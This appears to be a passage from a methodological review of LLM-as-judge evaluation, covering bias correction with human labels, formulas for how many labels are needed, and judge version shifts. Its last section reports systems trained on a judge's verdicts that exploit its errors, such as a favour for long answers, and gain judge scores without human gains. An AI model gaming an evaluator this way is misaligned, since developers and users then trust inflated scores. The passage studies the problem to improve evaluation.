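The judge's own win rate has the smallest standard error but is the furthest from the human one. The misclassification formula removes the bias but is less precise than the 200 human labels alone. It uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, not as direct evidence that people preferred the system 61% of the time. It then divides by 0.54, which nearly doubles the noise.

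Lee and colleagues calculated when their formula does better than human labels alone. If the judge is equally accurate in both directions, it must be right more than about 85% of the time, even with unlimited judged comparisons. None of seven recent judges met the condition on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving Alpaca-13B, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini met it when judging GPT-4's win rate.

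They also applied the correction to the Arena win rates of six models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human labels for 10% of the comparisons. It reduced the bias for every model, and the 95% intervals contained the human win rate at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models with similar win rates.

The advantage of the misclassification formula is that the labelled comparisons can contain a different mix of wins and losses from the benchmark, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. Estimating those rates once and reusing them for every system can give badly wrong results, as Fiedler shows. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, rated it 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates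 increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

The correction failed because the judge was much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's. With separate labels for each model, PPI++ estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, which is in the right direction but too large. These questions had right and wrong answers, but the same formulas apply to win rates. Correcting a benchmark's scores therefore requires human labels for every system it compares, which removes much of the saving.

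### How good the judge must be, and how many labels it saves

Arawjo recommends checking the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's on the labelled items, and aiming for at least 0.4. Arawjo advises against using the judge if the value is below 0.2, because it then adds too little to the human labels. When people and the judge each choose either side about half the time, these thresholds correspond to about 82% and 72% agreement.

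By this standard, GPT-4's 85% agreement in MT-Bench is good enough, but its 70% on pairs of similar models is not. The published percentages in the DPO study imply a squared correlation of only about 0.11 for the main match-up with the concise prompt, and those in the KTO study imply about 0.08 for the KTO model. At these values, GPT-4's verdicts would have saved few human labels. A second volunteer in the DPO study would have done no better, with a squared correlation of about 0.08.

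Under the guidance, researchers should also choose the items to label at random and label at least 30 for each system or condition. They should tune the judge's prompt on separate data. If the prompt is adjusted to fit the labelled items, the judge will make fewer errors on them than on other items, and the correction will be too small. The DPO researchers did not tune their prompt on separate data.

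Arawjo recommends correcting the scores however high the agreement is, and gives an example with 860 student essays on four topics. The average score of six model judges had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human raters, which many papers would call substantial agreement. A test on the judges' scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for all the essays showed none (p = 0.47). After a correction based on 30 human labels per topic, the difference in the judges' scores was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

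A framework published in May 2026 by Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives the number of labels to collect. Researchers first calculate n*, the number they would need without a judge. If the judge decides N items and its squared correlation with people is ρ², the formula for the required number of human labels can be rearranged as

n = N(1 − ρ²)/(N/n* − ρ²).

For an n* of 200, a squared correlation of 0.7 and 2,000 judged items, this gives 65 labels. Adding more judged items helps less and less, and the number never falls below n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here.

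The savings are much smaller for a typical chat benchmark. Telling a 55% win rate from 50% takes 783 human labels without a judge. With the judge in the example above, whose squared correlation is about 0.33, it would still take about 770 labels on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, and about 540 if there were 10,000 prompts. A judge saves labels only if it decides many more comparisons than people do, so relying on one requires more prompts as well as a better judge.

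The formula also depends on a squared correlation that researchers must estimate beforehand, and an estimate that is too high will leave them with too few labels. If the judge is more reliable on some kinds of item than others, Kim recommends labelling more of the items it predicts poorly. In one example with two groups of equal size, the best division was 33 labels for the group with a squared correlation of 0.8 and 61 for the group with 0.3.

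### New judges and new prompts

A human study validates one judge, with one prompt, on particular systems and tasks, but benchmarks change all of these. MT-Bench used GPT-4 as its judge, and length-controlled AlpacaEval used GPT-4 Turbo. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that adapt to individual users, uses GPT-5.4-mini. The six human studies evaluated earlier judges, so their agreement rates do not directly apply to GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-5.4-mini.

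Zheng and colleagues warned in 2023 that a new judge would probably change scores for single responses more than pairwise results. Pairwise win rates can also change a lot with the judge. In the length-controlled AlpacaEval study, Mistral Large had a win rate of 32.7% against GPT-4 Turbo when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, 28.2% when Claude 3 Opus was, and 45.5% when Mistral Large itself was. The five models tested stayed in the same order.

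*Omni-Persona* found a similar pattern when GPT-5.6-sol rejudged responses from 11 models. The scores changed more than the main ranking did, although a second ranking, based on the answerable questions, depended more on the judge. Such checks show that two judges agree, but both could have the same biases.

Replacing a judge with a newer version of the same model can cause larger problems. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient than the old one. The new Mistral gave a single score to 93% of the proposals, and 59% of the proposals in its top 30% were not in the old version's top 30%. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so a researcher who read only the comments might not have noticed the problem. Rewording the prompt restored some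 of the variation in its scores.

Newer or larger judges are not reliably better either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax models on human preferences and other judging tasks. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size brought a clear improvement. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found no consistent gain from newer models in judging search results, and the effect of the same update depended on the prompting method. Researchers who change a benchmark's judge or prompt therefore need to compare the judge with people again. They can reuse the original human labels and rerun only the judge if those labels are on responses from the systems under test.

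### Stronger systems, closer systems and other tasks

The human studies compared models from 2022 to 2024, which often differed greatly in quality. Today's comparisons may be harder to judge. Norman and colleagues measured how often 16 judges changed their verdict when the order of the responses changed. Most did so more often on JudgeBench, a harder set of comparisons, than on MT-Bench. For three judges, the rate was at least 2.4 times as high. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were instead more consistent on JudgeBench, so the best judges may remain consistent on harder comparisons.

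Even a fairly good judge can be wrong about two close systems, because a small bias can exceed the true difference between them. On Fiedler's maths questions, the two models' accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Mistral Large, acting as the judge, put one model 4.6 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. A leaderboard based on its verdicts would have shown a significant difference between two practically equal models.

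Researchers also cite the chat studies to support using model judges on different tasks. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), which tests systems that answer questions about recorded meetings, cites MT-Bench's "above 80%" agreement as evidence that model judges are reasonably reliable. That figure excludes draws and comes from choices between two chat responses, while the meeting study's judge scores single answers as 0, 1 or 2.

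Agreement varies too much between tasks to safely assume that a result from one holds for another. Kim cites a 2026 study of empathic communication in which the weighted kappa between experts and model judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 qualities. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, no judge was best on all four datasets, and the judge that agreed most with Chatbot Arena votes matched only 74% of them. The new Mistral version gave nearly every research proposal the same score, but it could still tell pieces of code apart when Zhang and Yang had it review them.

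### Systems trained to please the judge

A judge's validation is least likely to hold for a system trained on that judge's verdicts, a practice that is now common. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes how researchers use such verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning and to filter training data. Training then reinforces the kinds of responses the judge rates highly, including those it rates highly by mistake, so errors that once cancelled out begin to favour the trained system. In AlpacaFarm, this training produced a 10-point gain in the judge's evaluation but no gain in human evaluation.

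The AlpacaEval leaderboard may contain a less direct case. When Dubois and colleagues adjusted for answer length, open models trained with RLHF lost the most places. This is consistent with developers having exploited the judge's preference for long answers, deliberately or not, but the leaderboard cannot show why those models wrote such long answers.

Recent evidence is limited and mixed. Zhang and Yang tested whether six rounds of revision against a judge would produce improvements that only that judge recognised, and detected no moderate or large effect. This result is only mildly reassuring, because six revisions give much less opportunity to exploit a judge's weaknesses than training a model on thousands of its verdicts. Developers who train a system this way need human labels on its new responses, because labels collected before training cannot reveal the judge's errors that the system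 learned to exploit.
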